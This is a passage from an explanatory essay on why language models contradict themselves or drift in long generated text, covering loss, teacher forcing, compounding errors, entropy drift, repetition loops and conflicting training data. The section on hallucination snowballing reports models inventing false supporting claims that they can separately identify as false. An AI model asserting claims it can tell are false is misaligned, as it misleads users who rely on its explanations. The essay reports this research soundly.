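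Veličković and colleagues point out that loss can also rank models wrongly because it measures confidence as well as correctness. Suppose two models each assign probabilities to two possible names. The first gives the right name a probability of 0.9 in 90% of cases and 0.1 in the rest, for an average loss of 0.325 nats. The second gives the right name 0.99 in 93% of cases and 0.01 in the rest, for an average loss of 0.332 nats. The second model makes fewer mistakes, whether it always picks the likelier name or samples, but its loss is higher because it is so confident when it is wrong.

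### Too little weight on the earlier text

When incoherence adds little to the average loss, training also gives the model only a weak incentive to avoid it. *Coherence boosting* (2021) argues that ordinary training gives models too little practice with long contexts. A 1,000-token passage provides one prediction from one token of context, one from two tokens, and so on up to the full length, all weighted equally. The short-context predictions are easier to learn, and passages in which distant text changes the prediction are rare. But a model writing page three of a story needs the full context for every prediction.

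Whitammer and colleagues describe a conversation in which a speaker introduces herself as Natasha and has to repeat her name two turns later. DialoGPT, a dialogue model of that period, gave "Alex" a probability of 1.9% and "Natasha" only 1.7%. With only the last few words as context, "Natasha" fell to 0.0042%, so the introduction had raised its probability about four-hundredfold, but not enough to overtake "Alex". Exaggerating the difference between the full-context and short-context predictions raised "Natasha" to 20.5%.

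The effect was visible but modest in text written by GPT-2 Large. In human text, the model gave 4.03% of tokens a probability of at least 20% with the full context but less than 5% with only the previous 20 tokens. In text that the model produced by plain sampling, the share was 3.28%. The models are old, and larger models tended to do better within the study. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best correction for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, was much weaker than for small GPT-2 models.

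Giving important tokens more weight in training is another possible remedy. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, suggest that weighting all tokens equally may be one reason models struggle with long contexts. Fang and colleagues improved accuracy on LongEval by up to 22% with a training loss that gives more weight to tokens that are easier to predict with distant text. Their method still trains the model to predict one token at a time from real text. To the extent that it works, the problem was how training averaged the predictions, which is easier to fix than next-token prediction itself.

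### A decision that the model never learns

Reweighting works only if the model can learn the important token once that token has enough weight in the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple path-finding task in which teacher forcing removes most of the information the model needs to learn it.

Each problem describes a graph with several paths leading out from a start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and gives the start and the goal, which is the end of one of the paths. The answer is the sequence of nodes from start to goal. For example, if the paths are 7 → 12 → 45 → 3 and 7 → 30 → 8 → 61 and the goal is 61, the correct answer is 7, 30, 8, 61.

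| Answer so far | Next node | What the model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | Choose between two connections by tracing the path back from 61 |
| 7, 30 | 8 | Find the connection that starts at 30 |
| 7, 30, 8 | 61 | Find the connection that starts at 8 |

Only the first choice requires planning. For the rest, teacher forcing puts the correct previous node in the context, so the model only has to look up the connection that starts there. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

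The shortcut also makes the first choice harder to learn. Nodes 8 and 61 are steps on the path, so they could have helped the model learn to trace it backwards. Once the model can look them up, their loss is close to zero and they no longer help it learn a better method. The only training signal left comes from node 30. To choose 30, the model has to carry out every backward step correctly, and getting most of them right is no better than guessing, so it can't improve gradually. Under some assumptions, the time needed to find the right procedure grows exponentially with the length of the path.

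The experiments trained three models on 200,000 examples for each type of graph: a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. All three learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of paths, which is what picking a path at random would give. They had learned the shortcut of following whichever path the context started, so when given a random first node, they nearly always followed its path to the end, even when it led to the wrong goal.

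This error rate also matches the bound. A model that guesses evenly among d paths and gets everything else right has an excess loss of ln d nats per answer, so the bound is 1 − exp(−ln d) = 1 − 1/d. With five paths, the excess loss is 1.61 nats and the model is wrong 80% of the time. Longer paths add more easy tokens, so the average excess loss per token falls while the error rate stays the same.

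Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two remedies. The first makes the model predict several tokens ahead. Identical dummy tokens replace the correct nodes in the context, so the model has to work out every node of the answer from the graph alone. In most settings this was so difficult that the models couldn't even fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and solved new examples. They became accurate on the later nodes first, which suggests that they were working backwards from the goal, as they should.

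The second remedy keeps ordinary next-token training but reverses the answer, so that the model writes 61, 8, 30, 7. Every step is then a simple lookup, and even the models trained from scratch did much better. Next-token training thus works poorly when an early token depends on reasoning that the text leaves out or gives only later. Writing out the reasoning first might avoid this.

A model with the lowest possible loss would solve the task perfectly, so the task doesn't contradict the chain-rule argument. But models fail to learn it, even with plenty of data. It is less clear whether learning fails in the same way on ordinary writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that it might with novels that begin with a conflict, then give a backstory, and then use that backstory to resolve the conflict. A human author would often plan the backstory first. A model might learn to write plausible resolutions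 from the pages before them without learning to set them up, so its own stories would have arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings.

They present this as a conjecture and acknowledge that it is hard to test. Claude's ability to plan rhymes suggests that training on real text can produce some planning. A contrived ending is not itself a contradiction, but a writer who begins without a plan is more likely to reach a point where no good continuation fits everything already written.

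### If the loss keeps falling

However, all of this describes models with a given excess loss, and developers keep reducing it. Loss also falls on the tokens that matter for long-range consistency. Qiao and colleagues trained models with 109 combinations of model size and data, and found that loss on tokens that depend on distant text fell as a power law in model size and in the amounts of short and long training text. A formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest model's loss to within 2% on average. When they trained that 1.22-billion-parameter model further on about 100 billion tokens of long text, its scores on a long-context retrieval test showed no clear sign of levelling off.

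The formula can't hold indefinitely, because with enough data it predicts a loss below zero, which is impossible. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one version of the formula predicts zero loss at about 11 trillion tokens in each of the two training stages. Qiao and colleagues therefore treat it as a description of the range they measured. It supports the claim that long-range predictions improve with scale, but it doesn't show how close to perfect they can get.

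The bound shows how continued improvement would affect the rate of contradictions. In the example with 95% recall, K is 2.56 nats for a 10,000-token document, and the model contradicts itself in 92% of such documents. Halving K lowers this rate to 72%, and halving it again lowers it to 47%. Once K is small, the rate falls almost in proportion to K, reaching 8% after five halvings in total. A model could therefore improve for a long time with little visible effect on long documents and then become reliable quite quickly.

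But the guarantee weakens as documents get longer. To keep the same guarantee for documents ten times as long, the excess loss per token has to fall by a factor of ten. If excess loss fell as the 0.3 power of the amount of data, an exponent chosen only for illustration, this would take about 2,000 times as much data. The bound would stay above zero with any finite amount of data.

The bound is probably of little use for present models. Nobody can calculate K exactly, because nobody knows the true entropy of text, but we can put a lower limit on it. If a new model's loss on the same text is 0.01 nats per token lower than its predecessor's, the predecessor's excess loss must have been at least 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. When K is 10 nats, the bound permits contradictions in 99.995% of documents. It therefore guarantees almost nothing about any model whose successor improves by at least this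 much.

Models may contradict themselves less often than a weak guarantee allows. Excess loss can come from misjudging synonyms, punctuation or the spelling of rare names, and the total doesn't show how much comes from contradictions. A model with a K of 50 nats could be more consistent than most human authors if nearly all of its errors were in word choice, punctuation or spelling.

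## Whether errors compound when a model continues its own text

Excess loss limits how many of a model's documents can contain a contradiction, but it doesn't show what happens within a document after the first mistake. When a model writes, that mistake becomes part of the context for every later token. If it makes further mistakes more likely, long outputs could become incoherent even when each prediction is very good.

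### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in May 2023 that long outputs must break down. In the title of his post, he called autoregressive language models, which generate each token from the ones before it, "exponentially diverging and doomed". If each token has a probability e of being an error, and a single error spoils the whole answer, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example, in which an error rate of 1% means that an answer of 100 tokens is correct only 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time.

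The result depends heavily on e. With an error rate of 0.1%, accuracy falls to 37% after about 1,000 tokens, and with 0.01%, after about 10,000. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from similar arithmetic that small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row. At 99.9%, the number rises to about 693. The formula therefore sets a fixed limit on length only if e stops falling.

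It also assumes that the error rate e is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a text never recovers from an error. The error rate varies, since a full stop is much easier to predict than a name from nine pages earlier. If errors cluster in a few documents, the others have none, as in the earlier example of two models with 95% recall.

Recovery can keep most of a long text sound, but it doesn't make the text more likely to be free of errors. Suppose that a sound passage goes wrong with probability 1% at each token, and that a passage that has gone wrong recovers with probability 10% at each token. In a long text, about 9% of the tokens will belong to bad stretches, whereas without recovery nearly all of them would. The chance that a text of n tokens has never gone wrong is 0.99^n with or without recovery.

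A contradiction is harder to recover from than a clumsy sentence. If Anna's brother is Tom on page 3 of a story and Peter on page 9, calling him Tom again on page 10 doesn't remove the contradiction. A later passage would have to retract or explain one of the names. For contradictions, LeCun's assumption that nothing repairs an error is roughly right, and the weak points of his argument are the assumptions that errors occur at a constant rate and are independent of each other.

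*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) replaces the independence assumption with a measure of how strongly each position in the output depends on every other position. The accumulated error has an upper bound if this dependence is short-range and a lower bound if it is dense, meaning that most parts of the text depend on most others. Majumdar gives code as an example of short-range dependence and creative writing as one of dense dependence.

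That classification is debatable, because a line of code can depend on a definition hundreds of lines earlier. The theory also measures reliability by closeness to a target output, so a coherent story that differs too much from the target counts as a failure. The theory supports the view that compounding depends on the structure of the text, but it doesn't predict how often a model's stories will contradict themselves.

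### A few decisive tokens

The reply from Arbuzov and colleagues starts from the uneven error rate. They divide the n tokens of an answer into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and n − k others. Key tokens include factual claims, logical operators, references back to something mentioned earlier and changes of topic. With a separate error rate for each group, the formula becomes

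P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, because grammar and the surrounding text largely determine the other tokens. Accuracy then depends mostly on how fast k grows. If we set e_key to 1% and e_non to zero, three assumptions about k give very different results:

| Number of key tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
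|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Square root of the length | 90% | 73% | 37% |
| 9% of all tokens, but at most 20 | 91% | 82% | 82% |

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that k grows more slowly than n and may stop growing altogether, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. But the main measurement they cite is Fang and colleagues' finding that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant text, and Arbuzov and colleagues themselves describe this share as stable. If it stays the same as texts get longer, k grows in proportion to n, as in the first row, and accuracy still falls exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly than if every token were a key token. Stories also keep introducing people and events that later pages can contradict, and the number of contradictions in model-written stories grows roughly in proportion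 to length.

Their other evidence is less direct. They cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with less than a 1.5% loss of accuracy, and argue that this is possible only if k is effectively bounded. Compression shows how little of a text a model needs to keep to answer correctly, but writing the text may still involve many decisions that could go wrong.

Arbuzov and colleagues also cite majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the program picks the most common answer. This raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of math problems. They argue that if errors compounded uniformly, more samples would only produce more failures. But even then, if each sample is right 37% of the time and the wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right answer will usually win. The gain shows that wrong answers tend to differ from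 one another, which is compatible with LeCun's formula.

Arbuzov and colleagues call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation" and acknowledge that nobody has measured k, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark. They give good reasons to reject calculations that apply the same error rate, such as 1%, to every token. The claim that accuracy levels off in long texts is still a hypothesis.

### When no available model fits the data

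If some setting of a model's parameters reproduces the true distribution of text, next-token training has no built-in penalty for length. Rohatgi and colleagues also analyzed misspecification, where no such setting exists. This is probably the usual case, since a finite model has to approximate everything on the internet. It can also arise when developers train a small model to imitate a larger one.

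Their result again uses D, the Hellinger distance between the model's documents and real ones, which runs from 0 to √2. Let H be the length of a document in tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues show that there are cases in which the best available model satisfies

D² ≤ ε²,

but next-token training with log loss selects a model for which

D² ≥ c × min(1, ε²H),

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on ε or H. The squared error can thus grow in proportion to length until it is about as large as it can get. Quality can fall by at most D, so the limit on lost quality grows with the square root of length. If the best model has D = 0.01 and we ignore the constant, the selected model could have D of about 0.32 for documents of 1,000 tokens.

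The proof uses two models and three kinds of prompt. As an illustration, suppose every answer is 1,000 tokens long and every prompt has exactly one right answer. One prompt in ten is of type X, one in 10,000 is of type Y, and both models always answer the rest correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Type X prompts (10%) | Always right | Gets the first token wrong a fifth of the time |
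| Type Y prompts (0.01%) | Gives each right token a probability of only 0.37 | Always right |
| Average excess loss per answer | 0.1 nats | 0.022 nats |
| Share of wrong answers | 0.01% | 2% |

If training can produce only these two models, it will produce B, because B has the lower loss. Yet B gives wrong answers 200 times as often, and its squared Hellinger distance is about 100 times as large. Log loss adds up A's poor predictions over all 1,000 tokens of each rare failure, whereas someone who only wants a right answer counts that failure once. When answers are longer, each of A's failures adds more loss, so a model that avoids them can make even more short mistakes and still have the lower loss.

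This can happen because model A gives some real documents an extremely low probability, about e^−1000 for the right answer to a type Y prompt. Next-token training avoids the problem if the best available model is also close to real text by a stricter measure that heavily penalises such underestimates. If there is no limit on how badly the available models underestimate the probability of real text, training with log loss can produce a model arbitrarily worse than the best of them.

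Changing the loss function doesn't fully solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each token, there is a case in which its squared error is at least of order H times the best available, even with unlimited data.

The hard case in that proof is quite artificial, though. Each position has its own parameters, whereas a transformer uses the same ones at every position. The best available squared error is also only 2^−H. For a text of 20 tokens, that is about one in a million, and even 20 times that is only about one in 50,000. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave a stronger construction as an open question. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for token-by-token objectives, but it doesn't show that existing language models lose noticeable quality this way.

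The training data contain enough information to avoid the extra factor. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator compares the probabilities that models give to whole documents and limits the influence of any one document. In the example with two models, it would choose A. But it must test each candidate model against its strongest rival, which makes it impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, if a standard conjecture in cryptography is true, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant for a simplified class of models.

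### Uncertainty that grows during generation

These theorems describe possible failures, so we need measurements to find out which ones occur. One approach is to track entropy per step, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, as a generation gets longer. On human text, a model's average loss stays about the same or falls slightly from one position to the next. If a model wrote like people, its entropy would be similarly stable on its own text.

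Braverman and colleagues found in 2019 that the entropy of language models' predictions rose as the models continued their own text. They reported the exponential of the entropy, which is roughly the number of plausible next words. For GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released that year, the figure was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 in the model's own text after 700 steps, an increase in entropy of about 0.95 nats per token. The figure also rose for the three other models they tested, but for one, another transformer, it rose only from 28.1 to 34.7.

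They started each generation from a piece of real text and used plain sampling. OpenAI had not published GPT-2's validation data, so they compared the generated text with *New York Times* articles instead.

One of their samples shows such drift. The transformer's text begins with a company called Bluepoint Games, based in Vancouver, then mentions BlueKai, BluetoothQ Interactive and finally BlueMountain, a game developer based in Redwood City, California. These could be different companies, so the sample may not contain a strict contradiction, but the text clearly strays from its original subject. The sample isn't typical, because the researchers chose openings that had led to unusually long outputs.

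Log loss penalises this drift. Braverman and colleagues proved that adjusting the probabilities of whole documents until the mismatch disappears would also lower the model's loss on real text. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore wouldn't drift. But the penalty can be tiny, as in their example of the model that switches to random words. The exact correction is also impractical because it requires summing over all possible documents.

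GPT-2 was small by later standards, and we might expect larger models to drift less. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested this with base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, ranging from about 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used 5,000 examples each of Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model received 128 tokens of a human-written text, along with its writing prompt or programming problem if it had one, and continued it up to a limit of 1,024 tokens.

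Entropy per step rose with length in the models' own text, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Entropy rose at a similar rate in large and small models for Wikipedia and stories, but more slowly in larger models for code.

Cao and colleagues summarised this with a scaling exponent, which describes how the gap between entropy and loss changes with model size. The exponent was about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have a gap about 11% smaller on prose and about 50% smaller on code. The small improvement on prose contrasts with the steady fall in loss that Qiao and colleagues measured, in real documents, on tokens that depend on distant text. Models that get better at predicting long human text don't seem to improve equally at staying stable when they write long text themselves.

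### Rare tokens

Cao and colleagues propose a deliberately simple model to explain the difference between prose and code. In training, it only counts m tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary in which the i-th most common token has probability proportional to 1/i^α. It then generates text by drawing from the tokens it has seen. If it produces a token it saw only once in training, it derails and draws from a much more uncertain distribution from then on.

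The more likely the model is to produce one of these rare tokens, the faster its average entropy rises. For a large m, the chance of producing one at each step is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1).

If α is 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so 1,000 times as much data makes derailment a tenth as likely at each step. If α is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps, because the additional data introduce new rare tokens almost as fast as the model learns the old ones.

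Cao and colleagues measured α in their three datasets and compared the exponents that the formula predicts with the ones they observed:

| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Observed, Llama 2 and Pythia | Observed, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | About 0 | About −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | About 0 | About −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | About −0.2 | About −0.35 |

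The predictions are roughly right. Cutting the gap to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data if the exponent were −0.10, and about 2,000 times as much if it were −0.3.

Real language models do much more than count tokens, so Cao and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to concepts and situations that appear only once in the training data. For example, a story might mention an obscure medieval trade, leaving the model with little basis for predicting the next words.

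The evidence for this explanation is still limited, because three datasets are too few to rule out other differences between prose and code as the cause, such as how far back each token's dependencies reach. The explanation also assumes that a rare token derails the model permanently. The newer model families improved faster with size than the older ones, possibly because of a late training stage on cleaner and less varied text. The developers of three of the four families haven't published enough detail to check this.

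Rising entropy also does not mean that a model contradicts itself more often, because a model can become less certain just by drifting between topics, and it can contradict itself confidently. The measurements do show that plain sampling from a base model becomes less stable as the text gets longer, and that using a larger model does little to fix this in prose. Instruction tuning lowers the entropy again, so people who use chatbots rarely see this kind of drift.

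### Continuing a flawed passage

A model may also follow a mistake with more mistakes because it predicts text well. If a text is evidence about its author, as Andreas argued, then a mistake is a sign that the author is likely to make another.

Suppose that careful authors write 90% of documents and contradict themselves on 1% of pages, while careless authors write the other 10% and contradict themselves on 20% of pages. The probability that the first page of a document contains a contradiction is then 2.9%. If it does contain one, the probability that the author is careless rises from 10% to 69%, and the probability of a contradiction on the next page rises to 14%.

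In a perfect model, this inference adds no extra contradictions. The model writes like a careless author only as often as careless authors occur in its data. But a real model also makes mistakes because of its own limitations, and nothing in the text distinguishes these from an author's mistakes. So it may treat its own mistake as evidence of a careless author and continue writing like one. The articles with mixed beliefs in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia followed the same pattern.

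Teacher forcing trains a model only on real text, so the model's own mistake can also create a context unlike any it has seen. Real text may contain few examples of recovering from a mistake, because authors usually correct their mistakes before they publish. More capable models should handle unfamiliar contexts better, but they should also be better at recognising a careless author. Scale alone might therefore do little to stop a model from following one mistake with more.

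### Snowballing and self-conditioning

A mistaken claim can also lead to further false claims that support it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with at least one false claim. When asked to judge these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, so most of the false claims didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

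Suppose someone asks whether 91 is prime and a model begins with "Yes". To justify that answer, it may have to write that 91 is not divisible by 7, even though it could easily calculate that 7 times 13 is 91 if asked separately. As in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, the first word of the answer depends on a calculation that the model hasn't written out yet.

The answer about 91 would be false but not self-contradictory, because the explanation agrees with the "Yes". In this respect, snowballing supports the argument that prediction discourages self-contradiction, because the model stays consistent with what it has already written even when that means adding a claim it can identify as false.

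*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes hallucinations to associations between sequences of tokens, as when a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. On this account, a false premise or a series of wrong answers in the context would strengthen the association with the false continuation. Arbuzov and colleagues similarly suggest that after a mistake on a key token, later tokens tend to fit the wrong claim, producing fluent text that is consistently wrong.

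Sinha and colleagues tested for a broader effect, in which earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when the context contained their own errors from earlier turns, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The length of the context didn't fully explain the increase. Larger models were better at carrying out long tasks, but increasing size alone didn't reduce self-conditioning. We would expect this if the models were continuing the text with more of the same kind.

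Self-conditioning contradicts LeCun's assumption that errors are independent, but it doesn't make an error-free text less likely than his formula predicts. Until the first error, the model has no earlier errors to imitate, so self-conditioning affects only how many errors a flawed text contains. For a given total number of errors, it concentrates them in fewer texts and leaves more texts error-free.

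### Evidence of recovery

Some of the evidence suggests that models can recover from their mistakes, which counteracts the accumulation of errors. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) measured how much the mismatch between training and generation, known as exposure bias, harms the quality, diversity and consistency of generated text, and checked the results with human judges. The mismatch caused some loss of performance, but the loss seemed limited and didn't increase with the length of the preceding text.

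This seems to conflict with the rising entropy that Braverman and colleagues reported in the same year. The studies used different measures, so both findings could be correct. A model might recover well enough to keep each passage readable while its uncertainty about the next token slowly increases. Cao and colleagues later tested much larger models, so their experiments are better evidence about drift in recent base models, but those experiments don't measure whether a model returns to its subject after a particular mistake.

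Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to recover from an error, because they can write down a wrong step and then reject it. Sinha and colleagues found that this reasoning reduced self-conditioning and let models carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. But such models have usually also had reinforcement learning that rewards correct results, which should make them less likely to imitate a careless author. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the written reasoning from that of the additional training. Either way, the improvement isn't evidence that next-token prediction alone teaches recovery.

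Outside checks can also limit how much error accumulates. Majumdar shows that occasional checks and corrections by a perfect verifier are enough to do this. Compilers and calculators come close to being perfect verifiers for some errors in code and arithmetic. Novels have no comparable check, and finding a contradiction in one can be about as hard as avoiding it.

### Repetition loops

Unlike drift, which makes a model's next token less predictable, a repetition loop makes it more predictable. In real text, a line that has appeared three times in a row may well appear again, as in a chorus or a table, so a model can reasonably predict another repetition. Each repetition the model adds is then further evidence that the line will repeat.

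The sampling rule determines how easily a model can leave a loop. Suppose the model gives a 10% probability to leaving after each round. If the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the loop will last about ten rounds on average. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the loop will continue for as long as repeating is the most probable choice.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. All of them looped at low temperatures, which favour the most probable tokens. Smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family, and for most models harder problems caused more loops.

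Models trained to imitate a larger model looped far more than it did. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, while its teacher barely looped. Rohatgi and colleagues expect misspecification in such cases, because the smaller model may be unable to represent the larger one's behaviour. But the comparison doesn't show that misspecification caused the loops.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) found severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, including closed ones, so loops aren't confined to small open models. Base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models were about equally prone to loops of numbers, but reasoning models were significantly more prone to loops of statements. Next-token training alone therefore doesn't explain how often the loops of statements occur.

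Loops generally began when a model got stuck on a problem. Before looping, the model typically produced a surge of sentences reflecting on its own reasoning. Such reflection can lead to a loop, but it is also how a reasoning model would correct a mistake. When the loop consisted of repeated statements, a distinct shift in the model's internal state accompanied the surge, and *Circular Reasoning* used this shift to predict loops before they formed.

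## Training on documents that contradict one another

Incoherent output can come from inconsistent training data as well as from a model's own mistakes. A perfect model reproduces contradictions within documents as often as they occur in the data, but disagreements between documents need not make its output contradict itself. If one web page says that a bridge opened in 1931 and another says 1934, at least one of them is wrong, yet neither contradicts itself. A model can learn from both pages without ever writing a page that gives both years.

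### Two historians

Suppose that two local historians, Ada and Ben, have each written half of all the documents about the bridge. Ada's documents say that it opened in 1931, when Hughes was mayor, and Ben's say that it opened in 1934, when Clarke was mayor. Given only "The bridge opened in", an ideal model gives each year a probability of one half. If the program draws "1931", only Ada could have written the text so far, so the model then gives Hughes a probability of one. Compare this with a model that has learned how common each claim is but not which claims go together:

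| Model | Loss on the year (nats) | Loss on the mayor (nats) | Share of its documents that mix the two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the author | 0.693 | 0 | 0% |
| Treats each fact separately | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% |

Mixing the accounts raises the second model's loss by ln 2, or 0.693 nats, per document. When documents disagree, training therefore favors learning which claims belong together. But only documents that contain both claims contribute to this effect. If one document in a hundred names both the mayor and the year, the average increase in loss falls to about 0.007 nats per document.

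Separate samples from the ideal model can still disagree about the year, but a longer prompt can reduce this disagreement by giving clues about the author. If Ada uses metres in 90% of her documents and Ben in 10% of his, the prompt "The bridge, 90 metres long, opened in" raises the probability of 1931 to 90%, and a second independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 98.8%.

Clues about who wrote a text can also conflict. Suppose that each historian mistakenly gives the other's year in 1% of documents. If a text has used metres and given the year as 1934, there is about a 92% chance that Ben wrote it and an 8% chance that Ada did, in which case the mayor will be Hughes. The ideal model will therefore sometimes combine 1934 with Hughes, but only as often as the historians do.

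*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) further trains a pretrained model on pairs of biographies of the same person that differ in only one attribute. It then has the model complete sentences such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", which contain no clue about which biography to use. Many questions that people type into a chatbot are just as short.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

It is hard to say how often documents across the whole web disagree, but *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rate of contradictions in English Wikipedia, a standard source of training data. Of 700 facts drawn at random, a program that uses a language model to search the encyclopedia for conflicting passages flagged 44. People confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6%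 to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher, because the program can miss contradictions.

For example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year he was born.

Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 confirmed inconsistencies from articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7% of them, and in 42% of those the numbers differed by one, often in a date. Logical contradictions made up 17.5%. The rest had causes such as differing definitions and confusion between people or things with similar names.

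History articles had the highest rate of inconsistency, at 17.7%, compared with 5.6% for mathematics. Even the mathematics figure is above the overall estimate of 3.3%, so the ranking of subjects is probably more informative than the rates.

If 3.3% of facts in Wikipedia conflict with another passage, and the conflicts occur independently, about 63% of articles with 30 facts contain at least one such fact. Many of these articles could still be internally consistent, because the 3.3% counts conflicts with passages anywhere in Wikipedia, not just in the same article. Wikipedia's editors try to remove conflicts, so documents without shared editors presumably disagree more.

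Such conflicts also make errors harder to measure. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported by Wikipedia in FEVEROUS, a dataset for testing fact-checking programs, conflict with another passage in Wikipedia. A model marked wrong on such a claim may have learned from a different article.

### Recognising a kind of author

Real documents rarely name their author in a way that helps a model predict which facts they will contain, so the model has to rely on indirect clues. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that truthful sources share features such as a formal style. A model could then group these sources into a "persona" and use it to predict what a source would say about a new subject. The proposal covers falsehoods in the training data but not those that a model makes up.

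They tested this with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit popular misconceptions. A linear classifier used the model's internal state after the question but before the answer to predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%, which is better than guessing, and it rose as the model processed more of the question. The wording of a question therefore contains some information about whether the answer will be truthful, though the signal is fairly weak.

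After additional training on truthful answers to some of the questions, Alpaca also answered unrelated ones more truthfully. Human raters judged 58.0% of its answers truthful, up from 31.7%. Training on false answers instead lowered the share to 6.7%, and training on the same amount of ordinary question-and-answer data didn't raise it. If the examples had only taught individual facts, they should have had little effect on unrelated questions. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test has patterns a model can exploit, because "no" is often the right answer. On a second set of misconceptions, the truthful training raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

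A second experiment isolates the effect of the training data. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on equations, each labelled with an invented author's name. Every operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. In one version of the data, some authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, while others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each author was reliable on different operators.

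The models then had to predict an author's equations with an operator they had never seen that author use. If the training data included a consistently truthful group, the model predicted true results for an author who had been truthful elsewhere. A model trained without such a group predicted false results even for the most truthful of the new authors, because the most similar author in its training data used the false meaning of that operator. The models were extrapolating from similar authors, which gives true predictions only if truthful authors resemble one another.

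The models also apparently computed both answers before selecting the one that suited the author. Linear classifiers applied to the model's internal state just before the answer recovered the true result at least 92% of the time and the false result at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author the equation named. Results of an unrelated operation were much harder to recover. The ideal model of the two historians similarly keeps both years available until it has evidence about who is writing. Selecting the answer is easier in this experiment than in real text, because every equation names its author.

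Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found a similar mechanism in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts, then over a much longer period learned to separate true statements from false ones, which lowered its loss on later tokens. Experiments with pretrained models supported this pattern. The separation helps the model predict later tokens because a false statement early in a document makes another one more likely. The model would therefore use the separation to continue false documents with falsehoods as well as true documents with truths.

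### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

When a prompt contains no clue about its author, an ideal model should match the frequencies in the data. *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly tests whether real models do so, using models trained from scratch on mathematical problems where half the solutions were wrong.

The problems covered arithmetic, factorisation, equations and differentiation. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, a correct solution simplifies 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 6x + 15 − 4x and then to 2x + 15. In some corpora the errors were random, so a slip at one step might change the result to 2x + 11. In others the errors were what Krestnikov calls coherent, meaning that every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding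 a(b + c) to ab + c.

The main measurement is the share of probability that goes to the correct solution:

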